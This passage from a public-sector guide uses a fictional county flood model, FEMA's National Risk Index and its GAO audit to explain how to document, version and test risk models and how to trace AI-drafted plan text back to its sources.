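| Approvals | The county engineer, who did not choose the model, objected to the lack of a Millfield test. The director accepted the risk in May 2026 for one year, while staff look for evidence |
| Review date | May 2027, or sooner after a flood, a model update or major building work near the river |

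The most useful entry is probably "not tested" for Millfield. From this and the entry on the decision, the director can see that the choice of site depends on a number nobody has checked. Residents can also see what evidence the county lacks. For example, a retired engineer who remembers the 1987 flood could notice that the gauge data start in 1993 and offer the county the old file.

### When the model changes

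A record describes one version of a tool in one setting. Vought calls a change a "significant modification" if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The change can be in the software or in the conditions of use. Ashby's road embankment could qualify even though the software stayed the same, because water now flows differently than it did when the terrain was surveyed.

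Because this definition depends on a change's effects, an agency can't know whether an update has made its old tests misleading until it repeats some of them. The supplier's release notes are a poor substitute, since an update can improve results across 140 basins but make them worse in one.

Suppose the supplier releases version 3.3. Before switching, Ashby runs both versions with the same inputs at ten reference points. At nine of them the depth changes by 2 cm, and at the tenth, beside a culvert in Millfield, it rises by 60 cm. The average change is only 7.8 cm, so a rule that ignored average changes below 10 cm would accept the update. The county should therefore also set a limit for the largest change at any one point. It should recheck the Millfield depths, the exposure scores and the ranking before anyone uses version 3.3, because the comparison does not show which version is right.

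A supplier that hosts the model may replace it without telling anyone, and the same can happen with an AI assistant that drafts text. Vought requires agencies to monitor high-impact systems for changes after deployment. Before deployment, an agency that cannot see the code, model or data can test the system by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the supplier test data and asking for the results. Repeating a fixed set of queries every month would reveal many unannounced changes, although language models can vary their wording even when nothing has changed. The agency should keep some test cases to itself, because if the supplier trains its model on them, good scores will reveal little about how the model handles other cases.

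An update must not erase the old record. If Ashby overwrites "3.2" with "3.3", it loses the description of the model that produced the map the board adopted. The UK repository archives dated versions of each record. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues examined would go further by time-stamping and versioning all the data in the register. A county could get most of the benefit by saving a dated copy of the record with each board decision.

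### The internal record and the public one

Some details should stay out of the public version, such as the location of a pumping station's control equipment. Under the UK exemptions policy, officials start with a full internal record and consider how they would respond if someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. They publish the record after removing or generalising any details they would withhold. In the rare cases where they could not confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

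The UK government prefers a vaguer description to an empty field, so a department might write "locations of critical infrastructure" instead of naming the sites. If a department has to withhold a whole field, it should mark it "EXEMPT" and give a general reason. NL Digital Government reports a similar practice at the Dutch competition regulator, which rephrases sensitive details and describes some algorithms only in broad terms because full disclosure could undermine its supervision of companies.

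Claims of commercial secrecy need more scrutiny because suppliers have an interest in making them broadly. The UK policy states that companies selling tools that affect the public should be comfortable with this level of transparency, and that public bodies should make this clear when they invite bids. It also rejects privacy as a general reason for withholding information, because the record describes a tool, not individuals. A supplier may have a fair case for withholding its model's internal design, but the case for withholding test errors in Millfield is weaker, because residents need them to judge the map and they reveal little about how the model works.

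Deciding whether to withhold a weakness for security reasons is harder. Publishing the exact point at which a flood barrier would fail could help an attacker. But disclosing that the tool was not tested in Millfield would mostly help people who have evidence about Millfield, so Ashby could publish almost all of its specimen record. Staff who work with the tool should keep the full version, and the public copy should state its date and show where it omits information.

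### Do records become box-ticking?

Writing the record takes three to five hours by the UK estimate. Most of Ashby's work would be surveying watermarks and getting answers from the supplier, and replacing a "not tested" entry with a result might take weeks. The county would have to do that work for any serious check of its map, so the record itself adds little extra work.

A more serious objection is that staff will fill in the form and carry on as before. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23 they looked for, but on average each field was filled in for only 54.9% of records. Argentina's register had only five fields, but they were filled in for every record. Longer forms therefore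 do not guarantee more information. UK records were almost fully complete, perhaps because a central team checks each one before publication. That team checks the form's language and completeness but does not assess whether the tool works.

A field can be filled in and still be useless. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found that counting filled fields can overstate the quality of documentation, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the records in Canada's federal register of 409 systems obscured the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems required. Leaving uncertainty out of a flood model's record would defeat much of the record's purpose.

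The best case for records is that making them can prompt officials to examine their use of a system. Nieuwenhuizen's study of the Dutch register, *Algorithm Registers* (2025), concluded that the register was not yet a meaningful tool for transparency, but was "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations". As Peljto and colleagues summarise the study, watchdogs found the entries of limited use, and only 5% included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but registering a system made officials think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed practitioners, found that record-keeping changed behaviour for both better and worse.

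This evidence concerns AI across government and comes from the contents of records and what people say about them. It doesn't show that a record prevented a bad decision, but it supports writing a short record for colleagues first and making a public copy from it, rather than a long form written mainly for publication. Ashby could test its own record by giving it to a colleague who has never used the flood model and asking which version produced the map and whether anyone had tested it in Millfield. If the colleague can't find out, the record needs more work, even if every field is filled in.

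## Testing a risk model and recording its uncertainty

Ashby County's record lists its flood model as "not tested" in Millfield, so somebody now has to test it there and record the result. The four steps of testing are verification, calibration, validation and sensitivity analysis. Each has a different purpose, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Verification and calibration

Verification checks whether the software does what its designers specified. An analyst might run Ashby's flood model on a simple rectangular channel and compare the depth with a hand calculation, or confirm that adding rain never lowers the water level. Such checks would catch software that reads a terrain file in feet as if it were in metres, which makes every hill more than three times its real height. The Government Analysis Function lists techniques that range from reading through the code to stress tests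 and mathematical proof.

A model can pass these checks even if its specification is wrong. Ashby's model leaves out blocked culverts by design, so it can pass verification and still give the wrong depth behind one. Verification also covers less of a machine-learning model, because the model learns its rules from data and nobody has written down what those rules should be.

To a flood modeller, calibration means adjusting a model until it reproduces a known event, for example by changing the roughness of the river bed until the simulated 2011 flood matches the watermarks in Riverside. If Ashby's supplier had done this, the 0.2 m average error in the county's record would measure how well the adjustment worked, and the county would need a different flood to test the model's predictions.

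Statisticians call a model well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose the model gives a range for the depth at each of the 18 watermarks, and each range should have a 90% chance of containing the true depth. About 16 of the measured depths should then fall within their ranges. If only 11 do, the ranges are too narrow and planners will be overconfident. But all 18 marks come from one flood, so a single error in the rainfall estimate would shift the predicted depth at every mark, which makes the comparison closer to one test than to 18 separate tests.

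### Testing on new places and bigger floods

Validation tests whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use by comparing its outputs with observed events or other evidence. For example, a map that is accurate enough to rank districts may be too coarse to set the height of a flood wall.

A machine-learning model needs a strict version of this test because it can fit its training data closely and still do badly on other data. The Government Analysis Function describes the usual method, which is to build the model with part of the data, check it with a separate portion, and test the final version on data not used in its design. For hazards, the result depends heavily on which data the developer holds back. If the developer picks gauge readings at random, the test data may include the river level at 3 p.m. during a flood while the training data include the levels at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m.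 The model can then score well just by estimating a value between those two levels.

Ashby's supplier trained its model on 140 river basins, none of them in the county. To test the model on unfamiliar places, the supplier could divide the basins into five groups of 28, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until every basin has been in the test group once. Neighbouring basins should stay in the same group, because one storm often floods both. To test it on unfamiliar events, the supplier could also remove every flood above the 25-year level from the training data and see how well the model estimates those floods. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

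| What the supplier held back | Average error in depth |
|---|---|
| Random gauge readings from all 140 basins | 0.2 m |
| Whole basins | 0.5 m |
| Whole basins, and every flood above the 25-year level | 0.9 m, usually too low |

The supplier would probably quote an error of 0.2 m in its brochure. For Ashby, 0.5 m is a fairer figure for an ordinary flood and 0.9 m for the 100-year map. A model that usually underestimates large floods will also leave homes off the map. Even the stricter tests give only average errors, and the error in Millfield could be larger.

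### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much its results change. It doesn't require an observed flood, so Ashby can do it in Millfield straight away. Suppose the model puts the 100-year depth at a Millfield road junction at 1.1 m. Ten per cent more rain adds 0.3 m, a rougher river bed adds 0.1 m, and a rough sketch of the 2022 road embankment adds 0.5 m. The county now knows that a new terrain survey would improve its map more than a study of the river bed.

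The embankment exists, so the county should include it, which raises the estimate to 1.6 m. If the rainfall and river bed figures could be wrong by the same amounts in either direction, the record could read: "1.6 m, range 1.2 to 2.0 m; covers rainfall and river bed, not blocked culverts". Without the last few words, a reader might think the range covered every source of error.

Sensitivity analysis cannot show which rainfall figure is correct, or the effect of something the model leaves out. Changing one input at a time can also miss interactions between inputs. For example, heavier rain might matter much more once the embankment traps the water.

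Two methods can produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of fifty from the same data. FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023), the manual for an index that scores US counties on 18 natural hazards, gives the example of a county with $10 million of buildings and 100 lightning strikes. Two strikes caused damage, of $40,000 and $60,000. If analysts count only those two, the average loss per strike is 0.5% of the county's building value. If they include the 98 harmless strikes, as FEMA does, the average is 0.01%.

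### Why rare disasters are hard to test

Ashby's gauge record covers 33 years. If the county's "100-year" flood really had a 2% chance of happening each year instead of 1%, there would still be a 51% chance of no such flood in 33 years, compared with 72% if the 1% figure were right. A 33-year record with no such flood is therefore weak evidence for either figure, although one risk is double the other. The county would need about 150 years without such a flood to make the 2% figure implausible (less than a 5% chance of so long a gap), and the river, the climate and the town would all have changed by then.

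Analysts can find more events by pooling data from many places. FEMA's index blends each county's losses with those of the surrounding area and the region or nation, and gives more weight to the levels where losses vary less. A county with no recorded loss from a hazard in 24 years can therefore still have an expected loss above zero.

Pooling can also spread errors. An unusual loss in a rural county with few buildings could inflate the estimate for a neighbouring city, so in 2023 FEMA separated counties with large cities from other counties for eight hazards. FEMA still warns that losses from rare, severe events are difficult to estimate with its method. Earthquakes had probabilistic data good enough for an accurate figure, but hurricanes, tsunamis and volcanic activity did not.

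Old losses become misleading as places change. FEMA divides past losses by a fixed estimate of the value of what stands in each county. If a flood in 1996 did $5 million of damage to a town with $500 million of buildings, it destroyed 1% of their value. If the town has since doubled in size and analysts divide by today's $1 billion (in constant prices), they get a loss ratio of 0.5%, which understates the risk. Past losses would overstate the present risk if the town had built a sea wall after the flood.

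Historical tests cannot settle how climate change will affect a hazard. FEMA stated in the Federal Register (2023) that the index did not account for future conditions. In December 2024 it launched a prototype Future Risk Index, which projected county losses from five hazards under different emissions scenarios, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. A county that expects to rely on a pumping station for fifty years can't yet check such projections against events, but it can check whether its preferred site stays the same under several climate scenarios.

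Rural areas have the least data. Loss reports sometimes name several counties, and FEMA then divides the loss equally among them, even though all the damage may have occurred in one. Where a place has no suitable data, analysts can use measurements from a similar place, which the Government Analysis Function calls surrogate data. It advises them to explore how much the substitution affects the result and to reconsider it if the effect is large. If Millfield's stream has no gauge, Ashby could run the model with data from three similar streams in turn. If the predicted depth changed by more than a metre, the choice of stream would matter more than the rainfall or the river bed.

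The analysts could test the model against the 1987 file, because it describes a real flood in Millfield and nobody used it to build or adjust the model. For a fair test, they would have to run the model on the 1987 landscape, without the road embankment.

### How the National Risk Index works

FEMA's National Risk Index is well documented but incompletely tested. It combines its data with a fixed formula, so it is not itself an AI model, but like any index that ranks places, it needs the same testing as one. Machine learning has only supporting roles. The 2023 edition used a clustering technique to sort risk scores into five ratings, from "Very Low" to "Very High". FEMA's *Tornado Risk Index Rating, County, National Risk Index* (2025), which describes part of the December 2025 data, lists machine-learning estimates of snow depth among the index's sources.

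The index has three components. Expected annual loss is the average yearly cost of natural hazards in dollars. Social vulnerability measures how susceptible the people in a place are to harm, and community resilience measures how well the place can prepare for a disaster and recover from it. The 2023 documentation combines them as follows:

Risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor

Community risk factor = f(social vulnerability ÷ community resilience)

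Expected annual loss is the product of three numbers: the value exposed to a hazard, how often the hazard occurs each year, and the share of the exposed value that a typical event destroys. If $2 billion of buildings stand on a plain that floods once every 20 years on average, and each flood destroys 1% of their value, the expected loss is $1 million a year. FEMA adds crop and livestock losses for some hazards, and counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million.

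The function f turns the ratio of vulnerability to resilience into a factor between 0.5 and 2, which FEMA's user guide, *Determining Risk*, calls the Community Risk Adjustment. Two places with the same expected loss can therefore have risk values that differ by a factor of four. FEMA considered other ranges, including 0.2 to 5, which would have allowed a 25-fold difference. Because it had little research to go on, it chose a range that suited the index's principles and resembled earlier versions. An assumption like this is a good candidate for sensitivity analysis.

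FEMA checked the expected losses against recorded losses from 1996 to 2019. For 15 of the 18 hazards, the national totals agreed to within a factor of two. Expected losses from earthquakes and volcanic activity were much higher than recorded losses, because the method allows for catastrophes that didn't occur in those years. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but FEMA had used largely the same loss records to build the estimates, so this was not a test on unseen events. Errors in individual counties can also cancel out in the national totals. The check did not cover the composite scores that planners see.

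### The audit of the index

In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its findings on the index in *Disaster Risk*. The auditors found no established standard for models that cover several hazards, so they drew on international risk management standards and federal rules on information quality.

GAO found that FEMA had documented the index well, publishing its purpose, formulas, data sources and assumptions, along with the limits of the data for each hazard. For example, FEMA disclosed that the flood loss rate assumes a single-family home that would cost $250,000 to replace. It also warned users that the index cannot predict future outcomes. About 80 technical experts had helped design the method, and officials said they traced unusual results back to the source records to see whether they reflected real conditions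 or data errors. FEMA had given users much less help applying the results to a decision.

The main gap in testing was FEMA's inconsistent use of sensitivity analysis. Public commenters had questioned the equal weighting of the vulnerability variables, and some state officials said that the national data misrepresented sparsely populated areas. FEMA officials told GAO that the structure of the formula already accounted for each component's influence, but they did not explain why they had not tested that structure.

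FEMA's choice of social vulnerability data is the clearest case. In 2022 the agency convened experts to choose a source and analysed how the ratings would change under different options. It adopted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Social Vulnerability Index, which uses 16 variables. The experts also considered the Census Bureau's Community Resilience Estimates, which measure vulnerability despite their name, but found them unsuitable. They feared that errors in the data and models could make more vulnerable communities look less vulnerable, and vice versa.

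In late 2025 FEMA switched to the source the group had rejected. Officials told GAO that the new source aligned better with the administration's priorities while still meeting the law's requirements, and that an internal evaluation had found it suitable. The Census Bureau (2026) lists ten topics for the new source, including broadband access and the number of caregivers in a household. It does not list mobile homes, housing costs or racial and ethnic minority status, which were all in the old index. FEMA (2025) told planners that the updated data were "more accurate and useful".

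FEMA compared the old and new vulnerability values and found that they differed in more than half of counties. But it did not work out how either the new source or the hazard data updates it made at the same time changed the composite risk scores. GAO recommended that FEMA consistently run sensitivity analyses, including for major changes to data or methods, and publish the results.

DHS, FEMA's parent department, rejected the recommendation. It said that it had already conducted a sensitivity analysis for the December 2025 update, and that no further analysis was needed because FEMA had merged the index into another planning tool and would not be making ongoing updates.

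GAO replied that FEMA's comparison was valid but was not a sensitivity analysis, because it compared two versions of an input without testing their effect on the results. GAO also said that federal information must meet the same quality standards whichever application displays it. GAO's recommendation remains open.

GAO has the better argument because planners are using the 2025 scores now, whether or not FEMA updates them again. DHS also undermined its own case by referring to regular updates of the index's data when it accepted a separate recommendation on user feedback. The audit doesn't show that any county has the wrong score, and many rankings may have barely changed. But FEMA had both sets of vulnerability data, so it could have found out by running its formula on each. The answer matters because FEMA uses the index to identify Community Disaster Resilience Zones, which the law reserves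 for the places most at risk and in need.

### How one input can reverse a ranking

Three invented counties show why comparing vulnerability values is not enough. Only the source of the vulnerability data changes, while expected losses and resilience stay the same. (FEMA calculates risk for small census tracts and adds them up, but here each county is a single tract.)

| County | Expected annual loss | Factor, old source | Risk, old source | Factor, new source | Risk, new source |
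|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | $40 million | 1.5 | $60 million | 1.0 | $40 million |
| Alder | $10 million | 1.4 | $14 million | 1.1 | $11 million |
| Birch | $12 million | 1.0 | $12 million | 1.0 | $12 million |

Alder and Birch swap places in the ranking, so if there is money for two counties, Birch gets a grant instead of Alder. Birch's vulnerability value is the same in both sources, so a list of counties with changed values would leave it out. Cedar would be on the list, yet it stays first because its expected loss is so high. Counting the changed values therefore doesn't show how many counties changed rank, or which ones.

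Expected losses are uncertain too. If Birch's expected loss could be 20% too high or too low, its risk value lies between $9.6 million and $14.4 million. Alder's value falls inside that range under either source, so the ranking of the two is uncertain in both cases.

The agency could report all this in a short entry with the test results in its system record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change tested | New vulnerability source; all other inputs constant |
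| Effect on ranking | Birch rises from third to second and Alder falls to third; Cedar stays first |
| Switching point | Alder ranks above Birch if its community risk factor exceeds 1.2 |
| Other uncertainty | A 20% error in Birch's expected loss could also reverse the order |
| Not tested | Other ranges for the community risk factor; new hazard data |
| Reason for the change | Why the agency chose the new source, what experts objected to and who approved it |
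| Advice to users | Treat Alder and Birch as tied, and use local evidence to choose between them |

The test doesn't show which source is better, so the documentation should state the reason for the change on a separate line. For a national index, the agency should also publish both sets of scores so each county can look up its own scores.

### When nobody can inspect the model

The UK's *AQuA Book* has covered AI since its 2025 edition. The previous edition dates from 2015, when government analysts mostly used spreadsheets and proprietary software. According to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), the new edition follows a piece of analysis from scoping and design to delivery and sign-off, and adds sections on uncertainty and "black box" models.

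According to the book, the amount of independent checking depends on how complex the work is and how much harm an error could do. Analysis that largely determines a decision needs more checking than analysis that is one part of a broad evidence base, and new methods need more than established ones. Ashby's flood map would need a lot of checking because it supplies half the weight in a close decision.

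Before the work starts, the analyst and the person requesting the analysis should agree how much error is acceptable. The analyst then searches the plan for every source of uncertainty large enough to exceed that margin. In Ashby, the margin is 0.1, because a larger error in Millfield's exposure score could change where the pumping station goes. Setting the margin first keeps the testing focused on the board's choice between Riverside and Millfield. Otherwise the supplier might present a low average error that has no bearing on that choice.

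A black box is a model whose workings people cannot see, easily understand or briefly explain. The term covers many AI models, as well as conventional software whose design a supplier keeps secret. For these models, the book puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having experts in the subject check the outputs. It asks for different things at each stage:

- During scoping, the analyst and the person requesting the work should discuss whether a black box suits the problem at all, and whether the organisation has the skills to manage one.
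- During design, the analyst should assess the quality of the data, including the data behind any ready-made model, and plan how to test the model on data it was not built with. The analyst should also consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and decide what would trigger retraining.
- During the analysis, the team should carry out those tests and confirm that the automatic checks work.
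- At sign-off, the approver is responsible for confirming that the team has addressed the risks and ethical issues. The arrangements may include regular reports on the model's "health", since a model trained on old data can get worse as conditions change.

Ashby's planner cannot inspect the inside of the supplier's model but can still use this approach. A hydrologist could run ten invented storms of increasing size and check that the predicted depths rise with them, or lower a river bank in the terrain file and check that water spills over it. Engineers who know the river could mark any depths that look wrong. These tests may expose a fault without revealing its cause, and a model that passes them could still fail in a storm that wasn't tested.

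Much of the advice on black-box models in *The AQuA Book* is optional, and the book sets no pass mark. It also suggests testing performance in live use, but this would reveal little about a flood map's accuracy until a flood occurred. The book is more demanding about review after sign-off, saying that analysts should keep checking the inputs and calibration for as long as people use the results. It doesn't bind FEMA, but by its standard the lack of planned updates to the National Risk Index would be a reason for more checks, because the data will describe the counties less accurately each year.

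## Tracing AI-drafted plans and summaries to their sources

A flood map shows one kind of information, the depth of water at each place, while a single page of a mitigation plan may contain ten claims about damage, past floods, budgets and shelters. A planner who writes that page knows roughly which file each figure came from. When a language model drafts it, nobody knows unless the software or the planner records the sources during drafting.

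### How a draft goes wrong

Suppose Ashby's planner wants a paragraph on flood risk in Millfield. Before anyone types a request, staff must select the documents the assistant can search. The paper file on the 1987 flood is not among them, and no later step can recover it. Staff can also include outdated documents. If the folder holds the 2021 plan as well as the 2026 damage estimate, an outdated figure can reach the new plan with an accurate citation.

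The second step is retrieval. Forty years of files are usually too long for a model to process with every request, so a search program cuts them into short passages and gives the model the few that best match the request. A report on Millfield that calls the area "the lower basin" may rank too low to reach the model. Cutting up the documents can also separate a table from the footnote that qualifies it.

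The model then generates text from the request and the retrieved passages. It may fill a gap with a statement that is typical of flood plans but has no source in the county's files. It may attach a Riverside figure to Millfield, or turn "1.2 to 2.0 m, not counting blocked culverts" into "1.6 m". Citations make such errors easier to find, but *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating language models on natural hazards, points out that a claim matching a retrieved passage may still come from the model's training data. In that case, the old number could reappear in the next draft even after the county corrects the document.

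Editing is the last step, and people who edit make the same kinds of mistakes as models, such as leaving out caveats. For example, a planner might cut "untested in Millfield" to save space.

### What the output record contains

An output record should let a colleague work out which step caused an error. It needs six things:

- **Sources:** the title, version and page behind each claim, plus a list of every document the assistant searched. Without that list, nobody can see that a document was missing.
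- **Instructions:** the planner's request and any standing instructions the county has added to the tool.
- **Model version:** the model's name and version, with the date and time. Some suppliers give no permanent version number. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had this problem with two DeepSeek models and gave the dates of the runs and of the latest updates instead.
- **Draft:** the unedited text, because the same instructions may produce different wording the next day.
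- **Human edits:** what people changed and why.
- **Reviewer:** who checked the claims against the sources, and when.

Here is a fictional draft for Ashby's plan:

> A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year would reach 400 homes in Ashby County and cause $18 million of damage. Water at the Millfield road junction would be 1.1 m deep. The flood model has an average error of 0.2 m. Crews cleared the Millfield culverts in 2024, which reduces the risk of blockage.

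The record includes the planner's request for a short paragraph on Millfield "using only the attached documents", the model version and the time of the request. It also lists the 212 files searched, none of them from the paper archive. The county engineer then checked each claim.

| Claim | Source the assistant cited | Finding | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 homes, $18 million | Damage estimate, April 2026, page 6 | Supported, but the estimate leaves out the 2022 road embankment | Added the caveat |
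| 1.1 m at the junction | Flood map, version 3.2, March 2026 | Out of date: a later test included the embankment | Changed to 1.6 m, with the range |
| Average error of 0.2 m | System record, test results | Wrong place: the test covered Riverside only | Replaced with "not tested in Millfield" |
| Crews cleared the culverts | Board minutes, March 2024 | Unsupported: the board approved the money, but nothing shows that the work took place | Deleted; planner to ask the public works department |

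The plan then reads:

> A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year would reach an estimated 400 homes in Ashby County and cause $18 million of damage, not counting the effect of the road embankment built in 2022. With the embankment, water at the Millfield road junction would be about 1.6 m deep (range 1.2 to 2.0 m, not counting blocked culverts). The county has not tested the model in Millfield.

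The culvert sentence was the most dangerous of the four because it was plausible, cited a real document, and reassured readers about a hazard that the flood model leaves out. To catch the error, the engineer had to open the minutes and compare the board's decision with the sentence in the draft, since checking only that the minutes existed would have missed it.

At three minutes a claim, tracing a paragraph with four claims to its sources takes 12 minutes, and tracing a 120-page plan with ten claims a page takes 60 hours. A small county will probably have to check every number, place and date that could affect a decision, and sample the remaining claims.

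### FEMA's planning assistant

In March 2024, DHS announced three generative AI pilots, including FEMA's Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC), which was meant to help with this kind of drafting. The tool would identify a community's risks and develop strategies to reduce them, according to *Department of Homeland Security unveils new Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a notice from the National Association of Counties (NACo).

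FEMA chose its Regions II and VI, which include New York and Texas, because their communities varied and were at different stages of planning. Participants received online training and written aids on writing prompts and the tools' limits. They were to add local demographic and environmental data to the public documents the tool used, so that each draft would fit its community. FEMA hoped they would spend the time saved on public engagement and choosing mitigation measures. It also promised regular audits.

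Existing plans were attractive as source material because FEMA had already approved them. But a draft that borrows from another county's approved plan could satisfy the reviewers' checklist while describing that county's river instead of the local one.

DHS announced it had "successfully tested" all three pilots by October 2024, as reported in Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). It cited positive feedback and plans for further use for a pilot that trained immigration officers, but offered only the general lesson about improving users' understanding and hearing from communities for FEMA's pilot. The work still appeared to be preliminary, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. In January 2025 DHS released a playbook for other public bodies, drawing on the three pilots,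 according to Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025).

FEMA does not appear to have published an evaluation of PARC. There is no public count of errors in the drafts or measure of the time they saved, and it is unclear whether the pilot continued after 2024. A county therefore can't judge from the pilot whether AI drafting works. It could learn more by having its own AI assistant redraft two chapters of its last plan, then counting the errors and the hours staff spend fixing them.

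### What researchers have measured

The closest published tests concern disaster questions and response reports. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster for *DisastQA* and tested 20 models on them. For 200 of the open-ended questions, people checked how many of the key points in a reference answer each model included. The models answered with no document, with the right passage, and with the right passage mixed with four misleading ones, a mix like one a search program might supply.

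| Model | No document | Right passage and four misleading ones | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B (small) | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B (small) | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply when misleading passages are present. This holds for Gemma-7B, which did worse with the mixture of passages than with no document at all, but not for GPT-5.2, which lost only about one percentage point. Gemma-7B's result matters to a county that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

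Even with a score of 93.5%, GPT-5.2 missed about one key point in every three or four answers, since the reference answers had 4.4 key points on average. Sometimes it described an event correctly but left out figures such as the number of casualties. The score measures only omissions, so a model could add a false statement without losing marks. When the models had documents, the right passage was always among them, so the test does not show what happens when retrieval misses it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from late 2025.

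Kumar's more recent study tested AI drafting from poor source material. In August 2026, two DeepSeek V4 models wrote 261 situation reports (dated summaries of needs and relief work) from English-language tweets about five past disasters, and Kumar compared these with 121 professional reports. For Cyclone Idai, one AI judge rated the best set of drafts about equal to the professional reports in covering the expected topics, at 0.827 out of 1 against 0.821, but the other three AI judges rated the professional reports higher.

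The drafts looked complete, but in the three disasters with the most data they contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Between 85% and 90% of the figures in the drafts matched figures in the tweets, so the models had invented few of them. Most of the official figures never appeared in the tweets, so a better model could not have recovered them from the same material. The drafts also gave their date and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did. Kumar advises reviewers to check figures, dates and sources instead of headings. A mitigation plan is a different kind of document, but an assistant given the wrong source files could produce an equally convincing chapter.

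Better sources seem to help AI systems cite more precisely. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that drew on more than 1,100 documents about 13 humanitarian events. A small panel of five experienced humanitarian workers judged its citations generally precise.

Good writing is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), experts flagged 48 errors in 21 plans for handling research data drafted by a GPT model, an average of more than two per plan. The experts also often mistook these plans for human work.

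Error rates from older models can overstate how often newer models make false claims. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of medical answers, found unsupported false information in nine answers from OpenAI's o3 and two from GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 gave none in June 2026, though some other models tested that month did. Planners cannot assume the same improvement in their own documents. Even if only 1% of claims were wrong, a plan with 1,200 claims would contain about 12 errors.

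### Which prompts and drafts the law requires bodies to keep

A county can choose to keep an output record, but public records law may also require it to keep prompts and drafts. For US federal agencies, the current guidance is the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August. Whether AI material is a federal record depends on what staff do with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it to colleagues or saving it in an agency system for official use. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record.

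In the first of the guidance's two scenarios, an employee asks an AI tool questions for a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses or shares the answers. These are probably not records, even though she had switched on the tool's history. In the second, an agency already logs all its employees' AI use. When its security staff save part of the log to investigate an employee, that part becomes a record.

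Under the National Archives rules, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one it used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. It may destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, when it no longer needs it. The finished document follows the usual retention rule for its type, whether or not AI helped write it.

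A federal agency could therefore probably delete the AI draft of a flood chapter on the day it finished the plan, which would also destroy the evidence of where an error came from. But under the guidance, material counts as a record if an agency needs it for business or legal reasons. For example, an agency may require staff who handle freedom of information requests to save the prompts they used to search for documents. Ashby has a similar reason to save the prompt and file list from its search for past floods, because they would show why the assistant missed the 1987 flood.

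The federal rules do not bind counties, and local rules can be broader. King County, in Washington State, tells staff that prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business. The public can request them, and their content and function determine how long the county must keep them. The employee with the abandoned white paper would probably have created public records under King County's rules. Australian agencies have more discretion. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* advises them to decide which outputs, prompts, inputs and sources to keep based on risk.

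### Whether to log everything

Ashby could avoid many of these judgements by logging every prompt and response. Storage would cost little, because 100 exchanges per working day would come to about 25,000 a year, which at 20 kilobytes each would take up half a gigabyte. Staff time would cost more. If a resident asked for everything about Millfield and 500 exchanges matched, staff would need 25 hours to read and redact them at three minutes each.

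A full log also copies any personal data that staff enter, so anything pasted from the evacuation register would be stored in a second place, possibly with weaker protection. Logged outputs can contain personal data that no employee typed. Kumar found that drafts could repeat phone numbers and email addresses from the tweets.

Logging may also make staff less candid. A planner who expects a journalist to read the prompts may hesitate to ask which part of the evacuation plan is weakest, even though planners should ask that question. Others may switch to personal accounts, which would leave the county with no log. We don't know how often this happens, but the worry is reasonable when an employer can use the same log in a disciplinary investigation. Concern about candor is a weaker argument for hiding text that reached the plan, because residents have a right to know what the board relied on.

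Ashby should keep a full output record for any AI-assisted text in a plan, budget or grant application for as long as people rely on that document. It should keep records of searches that find nothing just as long, because they can affect what a plan leaves out. For example, if the assistant finds no evidence that Millfield flooded before 1993, a planner may leave out the 1987 flood. Where state law allows, Ashby could automatically delete other exchanges after, say, six months.

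## Deciding what data an AI tool may use

Before staff start using an AI tool, Ashby County has to decide what data they may enter into it. Once a planner pastes the evacuation register into a chatbot, another company has a copy. Deleting old prompts limits only how long the county keeps its own record of the mistake.

### Five classes of planning data

One flood chapter can draw on river levels that anyone may download, a list of residents who use oxygen at home, and the location of a pump's control panel. If staff sort these data into classes in advance, they can apply a rule to each class without calling a lawyer every time. The rules below are a suggested starting point for a body like Ashby, not a legal standard.

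| Class | What may enter a tool | Where the tool runs | Who sees outputs | How long to keep the data | May the supplier train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hazard data, such as river levels and terrain | All of it, with source and date | Any approved tool | Anyone | As long as a plan relies on it | Yes |
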